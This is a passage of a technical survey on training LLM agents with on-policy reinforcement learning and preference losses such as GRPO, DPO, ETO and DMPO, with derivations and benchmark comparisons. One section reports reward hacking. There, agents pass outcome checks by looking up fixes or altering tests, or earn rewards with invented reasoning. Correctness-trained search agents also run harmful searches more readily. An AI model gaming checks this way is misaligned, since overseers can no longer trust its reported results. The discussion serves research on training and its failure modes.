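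Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, reduce the noise by also comparing individual actions. Their method, GiGPO, looks for moments when attempts at the same task reached exactly the same state. In their WebShop example, one attempt opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right item and succeeds. Another attempt clicks through to the next page of results and fails. All three clicks happened on the same page, so GiGPO compares them with one another. It discounts the final reward slightly for each turn of delay, which ranks the right item first, the wrong item second and the next page last. Each action's total advantage is then

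$$A = A^{E} + \omega A^{S},$$

where $A^E$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, $A^S$ is the action's advantage over others from the same state, and $\omega$ is a weight that they set to 1.

With a 7B model and groups of eight, GRPO reached 77.6% on ALFWorld and 66.1% on WebShop, averaged over three runs. GiGPO reached 90.8% and 72.8% when it divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, and 90.2% and 75.2% without that step. GiGPO's comparison needs no extra attempts and adds about half a second to a six-minute training step. It depends on states that recur, as more than 65% of them did in ALFWorld. Pages on the live web change more, so fewer states may recur there, and if none do, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. GiGPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt scored 0, because the discounted rewards are all 0 too.

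Other results also suggest that coarse credit holds GRPO back. In *PACT*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on tool use over several turns. With GRPO, the 1.7B model's average score fell from 17.6 to 17.2 and the 4B model's rose from 25.9 to 26.9. With their own method, in which the agent makes its attempts unaided but expert runs guide the updates, the scores reached 23.1 and 35.8. MatchTIR, which gives finer credit to individual steps and needs no expert runs during training, achieved about two thirds of that lead over GRPO. In TextWorld, Wang and Ammanabrolu's 1.5B model scored 18% with GRPO and 88% with PPO, which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward after each token. The gap was smaller for a 7B model, which scored 79% with GRPO and 98% with PPO.

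### How training collapses

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained agents on simple puzzles and games of chance, and the agents' performance improved at first and then collapsed. The agents reasoned about each problem in varied ways early in training, but later repeated a few fixed phrases that had earned rewards before. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this failure the Echo Trap.

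In FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the rewards for repeated attempts at the same task became nearly uniform around step 40, a warning sign before the average reward collapsed around step 90. Once the size of the gradient suddenly spiked, the agent usually did not recover. With PPO, training only on the half of the tasks whose rewards varied most prevented the collapse in FrozenLake. These agents had just 0.5 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on WebShop improved without collapsing, so collapse isn't inevitable.

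*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) explains why tasks with uniform rewards harm training. When a group's rewards barely differ, the part of the update that comes from the task shrinks, but the KL penalty and any bonus for varied output keep their full strength. A group in which every attempt fails therefore changes the model in ways unrelated to the task. The agent's reasoning may still look varied, but it stops depending on the problem, until a reader could not tell which task it came from.

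The proposed remedy is again to drop the tasks with the least variation. In Sokoban, this raised a 3B model's best score from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO and from 12.1% to 21.1% with GRPO. In FrozenLake, however, GRPO's score fell from 70.9% to 67.9%.

Li and colleagues found that training their web agent on all failed attempts made it unstable, and after long training its output could lose the required format. So they left out some failures, such as attempts that ran out of space before giving an answer. On-policy methods can learn from failed attempts, but in practice their users still choose which ones to include.

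### Before and after on the same model

*WebSailor-V2* and *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), two projects on web research, report scores for the same model after supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. For *DeepDive*, Lu, Hou and colleagues trained two models of different sizes with GRPO.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
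| WebSailor-V2-30B-A3B | 24.4 → 35.3 | 28.3 → 44.1 | 61.7 → 73.7 |
| DeepDive-32B | 9.5 → 15.3 | 23.0 → 29.7 | 48.5 → 51.8 |
| DeepDive-9B | 5.6 → 6.3 | 15.7 → 15.1 | 35.0 → 38.0 |

The two larger models improved on every test, while the 9B model's scores barely changed. Lu and colleagues suggest that the 9B model may have had too little reasoning ability or overfitted to their synthetic questions.

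Size alone is not a convincing explanation. WebSailor-V2 uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for any one token. *WebExplorer* (2025) describes an 8B model that was also fine-tuned and then trained with reinforcement learning, and Li and colleagues list its scores as 15.7 on BrowseComp and 32.0 on BrowseComp-ZH, at least twice those of DeepDive-9B. Without the 8B model's score before reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell which stage was responsible.

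DeepDive's models also learned from far fewer demonstrations before reinforcement learning, 858 compared with about 13,000 for WebExplorer's. During reinforcement learning, DeepDive limited each attempt to 51,200 tokens, while WebExplorer's limit rose to 128,000.

Question difficulty may matter most. Lu and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-4o with a search tool had failed it four times in a row. Such questions could suit a 32B model and still be too hard for a 9B one. If the 9B model had a 1% chance of solving a question on each attempt, all 16 attempts in a group would fail 85% of the time. This is a guess, but one could check it from the share of all-fail groups in the 9B run. Changing the training questions did make a large difference to the 32B model. Reinforcement learning on BrowseComp-style questions that people wrote with help from an AI model raised its score from 11.4 to 22.2,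 nearly twice the earlier gain. Li and colleagues also came to believe that data and a stable environment matter more than the choice of algorithm.

These comparisons show that on-policy training can greatly improve a fine-tuned model, but they don't establish that the improvement required on-policy training. The second stage also used new questions and more computation, and neither project gave preference training the same resources.

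### Passing the check without doing the task

On-policy training reinforces whatever passes the outcome check, including tricks. If an agent looked up the fix or altered the tests, the two tricks that Tao and colleagues had to guard against, its attempt would score above the group's average, and the next update would make the trick more common. Wang, Wang and colleagues saw a milder version in *RAGEN*, where agents earned high rewards for attempts with incoherent or invented reasoning. Even an accurate check can leave out something important. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that rewarding correct answers made search agents more willing to run harmful searches when a prompt pushed them to search at once. Training on stored data with fixed labels can also reinforce tricks, because a run that passed by altering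 the tests becomes a preferred example if the labelling missed it. But a trainer can inspect a fixed dataset before training, as Tao and colleagues did, and the model can't earn rewards for new tricks it finds during training.

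## The case for training on pairs of successful and failed trajectories

Preference training penalises failure, as reinforcement learning does, but doesn't need a constant supply of new attempts. It uses stored pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other, and minimises a loss over them much as supervised fine-tuning does. The usual loss, DPO, comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which applied it to single replies. In tests on summarising forum posts and answering people's questions, DPO matched or beat PPO with almost no tuning. However, part of the text in an agent's trajectory comes from the environment, which limits how far the mathematics behind DPO still applies.

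### From a reward to a loss

The derivation starts from the penalised objective described earlier. For an instruction $u$, we want the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi}\big[r(u,e)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The solution takes the reference policy's probability for each run and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the run's reward:

$$\pi^*(e \mid u) = \frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e \mid u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,e)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(u) = \sum_{e} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e \mid u)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(u,e)}{\beta}\right).$$

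The normaliser $Z(u)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta \log Z(u) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The choice of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the optimal policy succeeds. If the reference policy completes a task 5% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the optimal policy completes it 99.9% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1 but only 28% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.5.

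Nobody can compute $Z(u)$ in practice, because it sums over every run the agent might produce. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(u,e) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(e \mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e \mid u)} + \beta \log Z(u).$$

So the reward of a run is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more probable the optimal policy makes it. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. According to this model, the probability that a run $e_w$ beats a run $e_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(u,e_w) - r(u,e_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both runs have the same instruction and therefore the same $\beta \log Z(u)$, which cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences gives the loss:

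$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e_w \mid u)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e_l \mid u)}\right)\right].$$

For an agent, each log-ratio is a sum over the actions in the run. The environment's outputs stay in the context but add no terms to the sum, just as supervised fine-tuning masks them out of the loss.

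### One update, worked through

Suppose the preferred run buys the shoes in size 9 and the rejected run buys them in size 8. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the modelled preference is 0.5. Some updates later, the log-probability of the preferred run has risen by 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and that of the rejected run has fallen by 3. The preferred run is now about 7 times more probable than under the reference policy and the rejected run 20 times less probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss looks like this:

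1. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$.
2. The modelled preference is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47.
3. The gradient carries a weight of $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$, down from 0.5 at the start.

The next update then moves the weights in the direction

$$0.1 \times 0.38 \times \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_w \mid u) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e_l \mid u)\big).$$

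A DPO update raises the probability of the successful run and lowers that of the failed one, as a GRPO update would with one positive and one negative advantage. DPO also weights each pair, and the weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the two runs. The weight would be 0.62 if the model's implicit reward were about 0.5 higher for the failed run than for the successful one. This weighting matters because *Direct Preference Optimization* found that a version without it could make a language model degenerate.

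These changes are small per token because they are spread over many tokens. In a run of ten turns with 50 tokens each, a rise of 2 nats makes the average token only 0.4% more probable.

If both runs begin with exactly the same five turns, those turns add the same amount to each sum, so the subtraction also cancels their contributions to the gradient. Training then acts only on what comes after the shared search and price comparison. GRPO needs many attempts to average out undeserved penalties on turns like these, whereas a well-matched pair cancels them immediately. Most stored pairs don't match this well, though, because separate runs usually differ in wording from the first turn.

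### Where the derivation is only approximate

The Bradley–Terry model assumes noisy preferences, such as those of people who sometimes pick the worse of two summaries. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the success should win 73% of comparisons, which corresponds to a margin of 1. An automatic check, however, ranks the success higher every time. The loss then has no minimum at any finite margin, and training keeps widening the gap between the two runs beyond the point that $\beta$ was meant to fix. In practice, a low learning rate and few passes over the data stop it. The loss also depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the successful run becomes less probable.

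Random environments cause a separate problem. The formula for $\pi^*$ assigns a probability to the whole trajectory, including the environment's replies, as if the agent could choose them. This is harmless when the same history and action always produce the same reply, because the agent's actions then determine the whole trajectory. *From r to Q* (2024) analyses this deterministic case token by token. The values of all the intermediate situations cancel, leaving only the value of the starting point, which both runs share. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) also assumes deterministic transitions when it extends DPO to multi-step problems.

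For the random case, *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives the part that doesn't cancel. Let $h_j$ be everything the agent has read and written before its action $a_j$, and let $V(h_j)$ be the penalised reward that the optimal policy expects on average from there. The reward of a run is then

$$r(u,e) = \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)} + V(h_1) + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\Big(V(h_{j+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_j}\big[V(h_{j+1})\big]\Big).$$

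DPO uses the first sum. $V(h_1)$ depends only on the instruction, so it cancels between the two runs. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much each reply improved or worsened the agent's prospects relative to the average over possible replies. Luck differs between the two runs, so these terms don't cancel, and the DPO loss treats them as if the agent's choices had caused them. The more the replies vary, the larger this error can be.

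For example, suppose one listing always delivers shoes that meet three of the five requirements, for a reward of 0.6. Another would meet all five, but 45% of the time the order falls through and the agent gets nothing. The safe listing has the better average, 0.60 compared with 0.55. But when a stored pair sets one against the other, the gamble wins 55% of the time, so DPO learns to gamble. An on-policy method that averages the rewards would learn to buy from the safe listing. (Part of the fault here lies with the pairs themselves, which record which run did better but not by how much.)

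How much this matters depends on the task. Running the same code usually gives the same result, and *Building Math Agents* and *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) rely on this to justify their loss functions. WebShop and household simulations such as ALFWorld are also nearly deterministic. The simulated customers in tau-bench are not, because a language model can answer the same question in different ways. Live websites also change between visits.

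One could correct for luck by training a second network to estimate $V$ and adding the estimated difference to the margin. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* acknowledges that this blurs the line between preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning, and leaves the idea for future work. Other offline methods have the same weakness. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) showed that Decision Transformers, which learn to produce actions associated with a requested score, also fail in random environments. Its remedy also needs a model of how the environment behaves.

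### ETO: pairing the agent's failures with expert runs

In early 2024, Song and colleagues brought this loss to language-model agents with a procedure called ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimisation):

1. Fine-tune the model on expert runs.
2. Let the resulting agent attempt each training task once.
3. Pair each attempt with the expert's run at the same task, and keep the pair only if the two rewards differ. The run with the higher reward is the preferred one.
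4. Train the agent on these pairs with DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved agent.

In the main experiments, Song and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, on 1,938 tasks from WebShop, 1,483 from ScienceWorld and 3,321 from ALFWorld. They ran the cycle twice for WebShop and ScienceWorld, with $\beta$ set to 0.1, and once for ALFWorld, with $\beta$ set to 0.5. They used a learning rate ten times lower for DPO than for imitation.

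A search algorithm produced the expert runs for ScienceWorld, and people recorded some of those for WebShop and ALFWorld. GPT-4 supplied more WebShop runs and wrote many of the rationales. Song and colleagues kept GPT-4's WebShop runs if they scored above 0.7. The run that ended with shoes in the wrong size scored 0.8, so it could have counted as an expert run.

The ETO paper compares ETO with imitation alone, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), PPO, and the best of ten attempts by the imitation-trained agent. The scores are average rewards out of 100. The unseen tests for ScienceWorld and ALFWorld contain variations absent from training, such as boiling lead instead of water.

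| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Best of ten | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The comparison with RFT is the most informative, since both methods start from the same imitation-trained agent and let it practise. RFT learns only from the successful attempts, while ETO also uses the failures, and ETO scored higher on all five tests. The difference was largest on unseen ScienceWorld tasks, at nearly 11 points. In one WebShop task, the imitation-trained agent looked for a hair treatment in the colour "3pc" and bought it without selecting that option, which earned a reward of 0.5. The ETO agent's run differed only in that it clicked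 on the option before buying, and it scored 1.

Some of the gains are small. On WebShop, complete successes rose from 33.0% to 37.5%, which is nine more purchases out of 200. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, ETO completed seven more tasks out of 134 than imitation did. On unseen ScienceWorld tasks, average reward was 12 points higher than with imitation, but the success rate rose only about 5 points, from 73.5% to 78.2%, so much of the gain must have come from partial credit. ETO also raised the average reward on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks for two other models, from 57.6 to 68.6 for Llama-2-13B and from 52.2 to 62.5 for Mistral-7B, so its benefit over imitation is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

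### When ETO made the agent worse

Additional rounds of training eventually made the agent worse. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, it improved over the first two rounds and declined in the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent performed worse than the one trained by imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to reusing the same tasks and expert runs in every round. Only the failed half of each pair can change, so the model starts to overfit to the contrasts it has already seen. They think ALFWorld's all-or-nothing reward makes the problem worse.

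Preference training also did badly when Llama-2 had not first been trained by imitation. The model attempted the WebShop tasks with some randomness in its choices, and its better runs were paired with its worse ones for training.

| Training without expert runs | Average reward on WebShop |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO | 12.5 |
| RFT | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |

ETO alone made the agent perform worse than it did with no training. One likely reason is that most of the "better" runs were still poor, and DPO only trains the model to prefer them to even worse ones. RFT trains the model directly on the best attempts, which gives it good examples to copy. Applying ETO after RFT added another 2.8 points.

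The third negative result came from trying to find the bad actions within a run. Song and colleagues replayed the first part of an expert run and then let the agent take over. They compared its first action with the expert's action at that point, and labelled the one that led to the higher final reward as better. With the usual settings, the WebShop score fell from 63.1 to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a $\beta$ of 0.5 prevented this, but the agent then scored 62.8, no better than before. Mixing these action pairs with whole-run pairs gave 64.3, below the 67.4 from whole-run pairs alone.

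Song and colleagues suspect that inaccurate labels caused this result. The agent may take a good action but make a mistake three turns later, in which case the final reward marks the good action as the worse one. The result is evidence against this naive labelling but not against step-level training in general, and later critical-step methods estimate the value of an action more carefully.

### Was PPO a fair opponent?

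PPO scored 29.1 on unseen ALFWorld tasks, far below ETO's 72.4, but this result reflects an unstable training run and doesn't show how much an agent can learn from on-policy practice. PPO started from the imitation-trained agent, which already scored 67.2, so training cut its score by more than half.

Later results with PPO are much better. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld and WebShop without an imitation stage. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) reports the same models' scores before training.

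| Model | Test | Success before training | Success after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 4.1% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 14.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 5.2% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 7.8% | 68.7% |

Qwen2.5 is a newer and better model than Llama-2, which surely explains part of the difference. A weak start doesn't explain all of it, because untrained Llama-2 completed 7.5% of the WebShop tasks, almost the same as the 7B Qwen model. After imitation and PPO, Llama-2 completed 33.5%, half a percentage point more than after imitation alone.

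The two sets of experiments also differ in their prompts and in how much of the history the agent reads. The later agents see only the two most recent steps, and their ALFWorld prompt lists the actions that are currently possible, which rules out many mistakes. The number of training attempts may also matter. A PPO run in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) makes about 20,000 attempts (128 in each of 160 iterations), while one pass of ETO over ALFWorld makes 3,321. In their released code, Song and colleagues describe training scripts for imitation and DPO but not for PPO, so it is hard to tell how long their PPO run was or how carefully they tuned it.

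PPO's score of 29.1 is therefore a poor estimate of what on-policy training can do on ALFWorld, though this doesn't show that PPO would beat ETO on equal terms. A fairer reading is that PPO was easy to get wrong in early 2024 and DPO was less so, which favours DPO for a team with little time for tuning. ETO's lead over imitation and RFT doesn't depend on the PPO result.

### DMPO: a loss for many turns

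Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, accept ETO's approach but object to its loss. They argue that DPO suits only single replies, because over several turns each new state has its own normaliser, and these do not cancel. This claim is too strong, since the derivation in *From r to Q* shows that the normalisers do cancel in deterministic environments. But their alternative, DMPO, also addresses a practical problem for DPO, which is that failed runs are often much longer than successful ones.

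DMPO changes what the KL penalty applies to. Ordinary DPO keeps the policy's choice of actions close to the reference. DMPO compares the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy gets into a situation $h$ and takes action $a$ there, with later turns counting for less:

$$d^{\pi}(h,a) \;\propto\; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,j-1}\, \Pr(h_j = h \text{ and } a_j = a).$$

Here $n$ is the number of turns, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later turns lose importance. The sign $\propto$ means the values are scaled to add up to 1. The idea comes from research on imitation, where a penalty on actions alone gives little guidance in situations the expert never met. Penalising occupancy instead favours actions that lead back to familiar situations.

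With this penalty there is a single normaliser for all situations. It would still fail to cancel between runs of different lengths, so Shi and colleagues also divide each run's total reward by a factor that depends on its length. A run $e$ of $n$ turns then has the score

$$G_\theta(e) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi_j \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{\gamma^{\,j-1}-\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma^{\,n}},$$

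and the loss compares the scores of the two runs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G_\theta(e_w) - G_\theta(e_l)\,]\big)\Big].$$

This is the DPO loss with a weight $\phi_j$ on each turn. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a run of ten turns, the first turn has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. The weights also limit the influence of long runs. In DPO, a failed run of 30 turns contributes 30 terms at full weight. In DMPO with the same $\gamma$, its weights add up to 8.7, and the total stays below 10 for a run of any length. This helps when an agent gets stuck and repeats the same useless action twenty times.

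The weights also have a drawback when the mistake comes later in the trajectory. In the failed shopping trip, the first search was fine and the mistake came at turn six, so DMPO would give the mistake about a third of the weight of the harmless search. Raising $\gamma$ only partly helps. Even as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights fall in a straight line from the first turn to the last, so the weight at turn six of ten can never exceed one half.

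DMPO doesn't fully avoid the approximation either. The theoretically best occupancy measure may be impossible for any policy to produce, since an agent can't reach the checkout more often than it reaches the pages leading there. Shi and colleagues say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in general for tasks of this kind, and call DMPO a good approximation.

Their experiments repeat ETO's setting with the same Llama-2 model. The table sets their results beside the original ones.

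| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 |
| SFT, rerun | 63.1 | 56.8 | 56.0 |
| ETO, original | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| ETO, rerun | 69.8 | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| DMPO | 70.1 | 72.4 | 61.7 |

DMPO beats the rerun of ETO on all three tests, but by less than a point on two of them. ETO's original and rerun scores differ by 2.4 to 5.3 points, so details of the set-up mattered more than the choice of loss. On both ScienceWorld tests, DMPO scores below ETO's original results. Preference training still beats imitation in the rerun.

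Even so, the loss remains in use. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes command-line agents trained with DMPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring runs.

### Choosing which runs to pair

The quality of the failed runs mattered more than the choice of loss. Many of the failures that Shi and colleagues collected consisted of repeated actions or meaningless words. They trained once with all the failures as rejected runs and once with the repetitive or meaningless ones filtered out. Filtering raised DMPO's score from 66.6 to 70.1 on WebShop and from 61.9 to 72.4 on seen ScienceWorld tasks. Switching from DPO to DMPO on the unfiltered runs added only 2.5 and 1.8 points on the same tests.

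This makes sense, because learning to avoid gibberish doesn't teach a model which size of shoe to buy. A plausible mistake is a better rejected example, since the model has to learn something about the task to tell it from a successful run. Training on junk may even do harm. With junk runs as the rejected examples, the Llama-2 agent scored 47.4 on seen ALFWorld tasks with DPO and 43.3 with DMPO, while Song and colleagues had reported 60.0 for the same model after imitation alone. On ScienceWorld, DPO's results fell quickly as the junk runs grew longer, whereas DMPO's held up.

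The preferred run can come from an expert or from the agent itself. An expert run gives the trainer a pair for every task the agent fails, including tasks it never solves. But expert and agent runs may also differ in ways unrelated to success. If GPT-4 wrote the expert's rationales, a model could lower the loss partly by making GPT-4's phrasing more probable relative to its own. Fine-tuning the agent on expert runs first reduces this difference but may not remove it.

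Pairs of the agent's own runs avoid the problem, but they require several attempts at each task, with at least one better than another. *Building Math Agents* describes ways to get that variety, such as sampling many attempts and keeping only the best and the worst, making the agent's choices more random, or collecting runs from models saved at different stages of training.

It also derives an agent version of KTO, a related loss that uses a good or bad label for each run instead of pairs. Training can therefore still use tasks where every run failed.

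Someone or something then has to decide which run is better. An outcome check is the simplest option and works well when the task has a definite answer, such as a number, or a set of software tests. As in on-policy training, however, it also rewards runs that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

A graded score gives more pairs than a pass/fail score, because two failed runs can still score differently. ETO uses WebShop's partial credit in this way, and *LiteCoder-Terminal* relies on automatically written verifiers. But DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair of runs that scored 0.8 and 0.6 counts as much as a perfect run paired with a total failure, even though the 0.8 run also failed the task. A trainer could require a minimum difference in score, or require the preferred run to be a complete success, but either rule would leave fewer pairs.

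Where no reliable check exists, a model can judge the runs. An outcome reward model learns from past runs to predict whether a new one succeeded. A process reward model scores each step instead. One way to train it without human labels is to continue from a given step many times and record how often the continuations reach the right answer. The whole run can then take the score of its weakest step, so one bad click would give an otherwise sensible shopping run a low score. Zhou and colleagues used a language model as the judge for their web-research agent. Such a judge makes mistakes, and if it reverses a pair, DPO makes the bad run more probable and the good run less probable.

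A trainer who collects pairs in several rounds must also choose whether to keep the original fine-tuned model as the reference policy or replace it after each round with the latest model. A fixed reference holds the agent near its starting point throughout, while an updated one limits only how far it moves in each round, so the agent can move much further in total. In the experiments in *Building Math Agents*, updating the reference gave better results on the kinds of problem the model had practised. A fixed reference should better protect the model's other abilities.

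## Which steps of a failed trajectory deserve the blame

In the failed shopping trip, the agent made one clear mistake, the click on size 8 at turn six. DPO on whole trajectories still pushes down the probability of all ten actions, because the rejected run contributes

$$-\beta\, w \sum_{j=1}^{10} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)$$

to the update, with the same factor in front of every action. As before, $h_j$ is the history before action $a_j$, and $w$ is the weight of the pair.

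Even a person who reads the run can't always tell which steps are to blame. The purchase at turn ten was arguably a second mistake, because the agent could still have gone back and changed the size.

### When the good steps cancel out

Identical opening turns cancel out within a single pair. Other good steps can cancel out across many pairs, because preferred runs contain them too. Take a situation $h$ that preferred and rejected runs reach equally often. At the start of training, when every pair has the same weight, the average push on an action $a$ in that situation is proportional to

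$$p_w(a \mid h) - p_l(a \mid h),$$

the share of preferred runs that take the action minus the share of rejected runs that do. Suppose that all the preferred runs choose size 9, and so do 60% of the rejected ones, which failed for other reasons. Size 9 then gets a push of 0.4 and size 8 a push of −0.4. Over many pairs, the blame settles on the right click without anyone labelling it.

GRPO averages out undeserved penalties in much the same way. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards and no clipping, GRPO's update combines the same differences between successful and failed runs as DPO's, but with different positive weights. However, GRPO keeps collecting new attempts to average over, while an offline dataset has a fixed number of pairs.

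Once two runs no longer share the same text, the cancellation depends on the model treating similar histories alike. This is more plausible when both runs come from the same model and the task is short. The cancellation does not happen in situations that only failed runs reach. In turns seven to ten of the shopping trip, for example, size 8 is selected, which never happens in an expert run. If the agent had noticed its mistake, switched to size 9 and then failed for an unrelated reason, training would penalise the correction, and no expert run would offset the penalty.

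Truong and colleagues try to strengthen the cancellation by matching steps explicitly. They pair each step of the successful run with the most similar step in the failed run, based on the action, the tool and the agent's memory. Each pair has its own DPO loss. With a 7B model, DPO on whole runs scored 21.3% on GAIA, and adding the matched steps raised this to 36.2%. Giving more weight to the comparisons that the model still got wrong raised it to 41.7%. The procedure needs no step scores, but it doesn't check whether a matched step caused the failure. It also builds its pairs from new attempts during training, so the result is evidence about how to compare runs, not about offline data.

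### Finishing the run many times from each step

A more direct approach is to measure how much an action changes the chance of success. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, do this with repeated rollouts. Their method, IPR, works as follows:

1. Replay an expert's run up to some turn, then let the fine-tuned agent choose its own action and finish the task.
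2. Estimate the value of the expert's action and of the agent's. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned agent finishes the task five times after each action, and the average final reward is the action's step reward.
3. If the agent's action scores lower by more than a set margin, and its run also ended with a lower reward, make a preference pair from the two runs, starting at that turn.
4. Train with DPO on these pairs, with DPO on whole runs and with the SFT loss on the successful runs, then repeat with the improved agent.

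In the shopping example, the frozen copy might succeed four times out of five after the click on size 9 and never after the click on size 8. The pair would begin at turn six, so training would not penalise the search or the price comparison. It would still penalise everything after the click on size 8, because the rejected half of the pair is the entire rest of that run.

ETO's step-level variant, which made the agent much worse, labelled each action from a single rollout. Using five rollouts is better, but five is still few. If the expert's action and an alternative each lead to success half the time in a pass-or-fail task, the expert's will score higher by chance in 38% of such comparisons. Requiring a gap of more than 0.5, as Xiong and colleagues did in ALFWorld, cuts this to 5%. In WebShop they required a gap of only 0.01. Partial credit makes the averages there less noisy, but such a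 small margin filters out very little. When they checked WebShop pairs against a hand-written scoring rule, up to 82% ranked the two actions correctly. That check used a margin of 0.35, so the pairs they trained on were probably less accurate.

Even so, IPR did better than ETO. With Llama-2-7B, the average reward over WebShop, ALFWorld's two tests and InterCodeSQL, where agents answer questions by querying a database, was 60.6 for imitation, 66.4 for ETO and 69.4 for IPR. Part of IPR's lead may come from its added SFT loss, which ETO's preference stage doesn't have. Removing that loss hurt IPR more than removing anything else, lowering its WebShop score from 71.3 to 61.8. When only the step-level pairs were removed, the WebShop score fell to 66.4, and scores fell by 3.3 points on InterCodeSQL and 4.5 on ALFWorld's unseen tasks. These drops are a better estimate of what step-level blame contributed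 than IPR's lead over ETO. The scores for IPR and ETO are the best from several rounds of training. IPR's WebShop score peaked after the fourth round and fell to 68.1 after the fifth.

Xiong and colleagues also trained a reward model on 70,000 actions already scored this way, so that it could replace new rollouts. With the reward model, the WebShop score was 68.9, an improvement over ETO well under half as large as the one from rollouts.

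### Groups of actions

IPR's advantage almost disappeared in a later comparison. In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained newer Qwen2.5 models with three random seeds for each method. IPR averaged 63.8 and ETO 63.5 with the 7B model, and the gap was even smaller with the 1.5B model. For ALFWorld, collecting IPR's step-level pairs took about 750,000 model calls, compared with about 30,000 for ETO's data.

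Gao and colleagues argue that single actions are often the wrong unit for assigning blame. To take an apple out of a fridge, an agent must walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and opening the fridge achieves little without the other two actions. Their method, hierarchical preference learning (HPL), divides each expert run into short groups of actions. From the start of each group, the fine-tuned agent takes the same number of actions itself. HPL then runs five rollouts from the end of each version to estimate which left the agent better off. DPO compares only the actions inside the two groups, so it does not blame the agent's later actions. HPL adds this group-level loss to the three losses that IPR uses.

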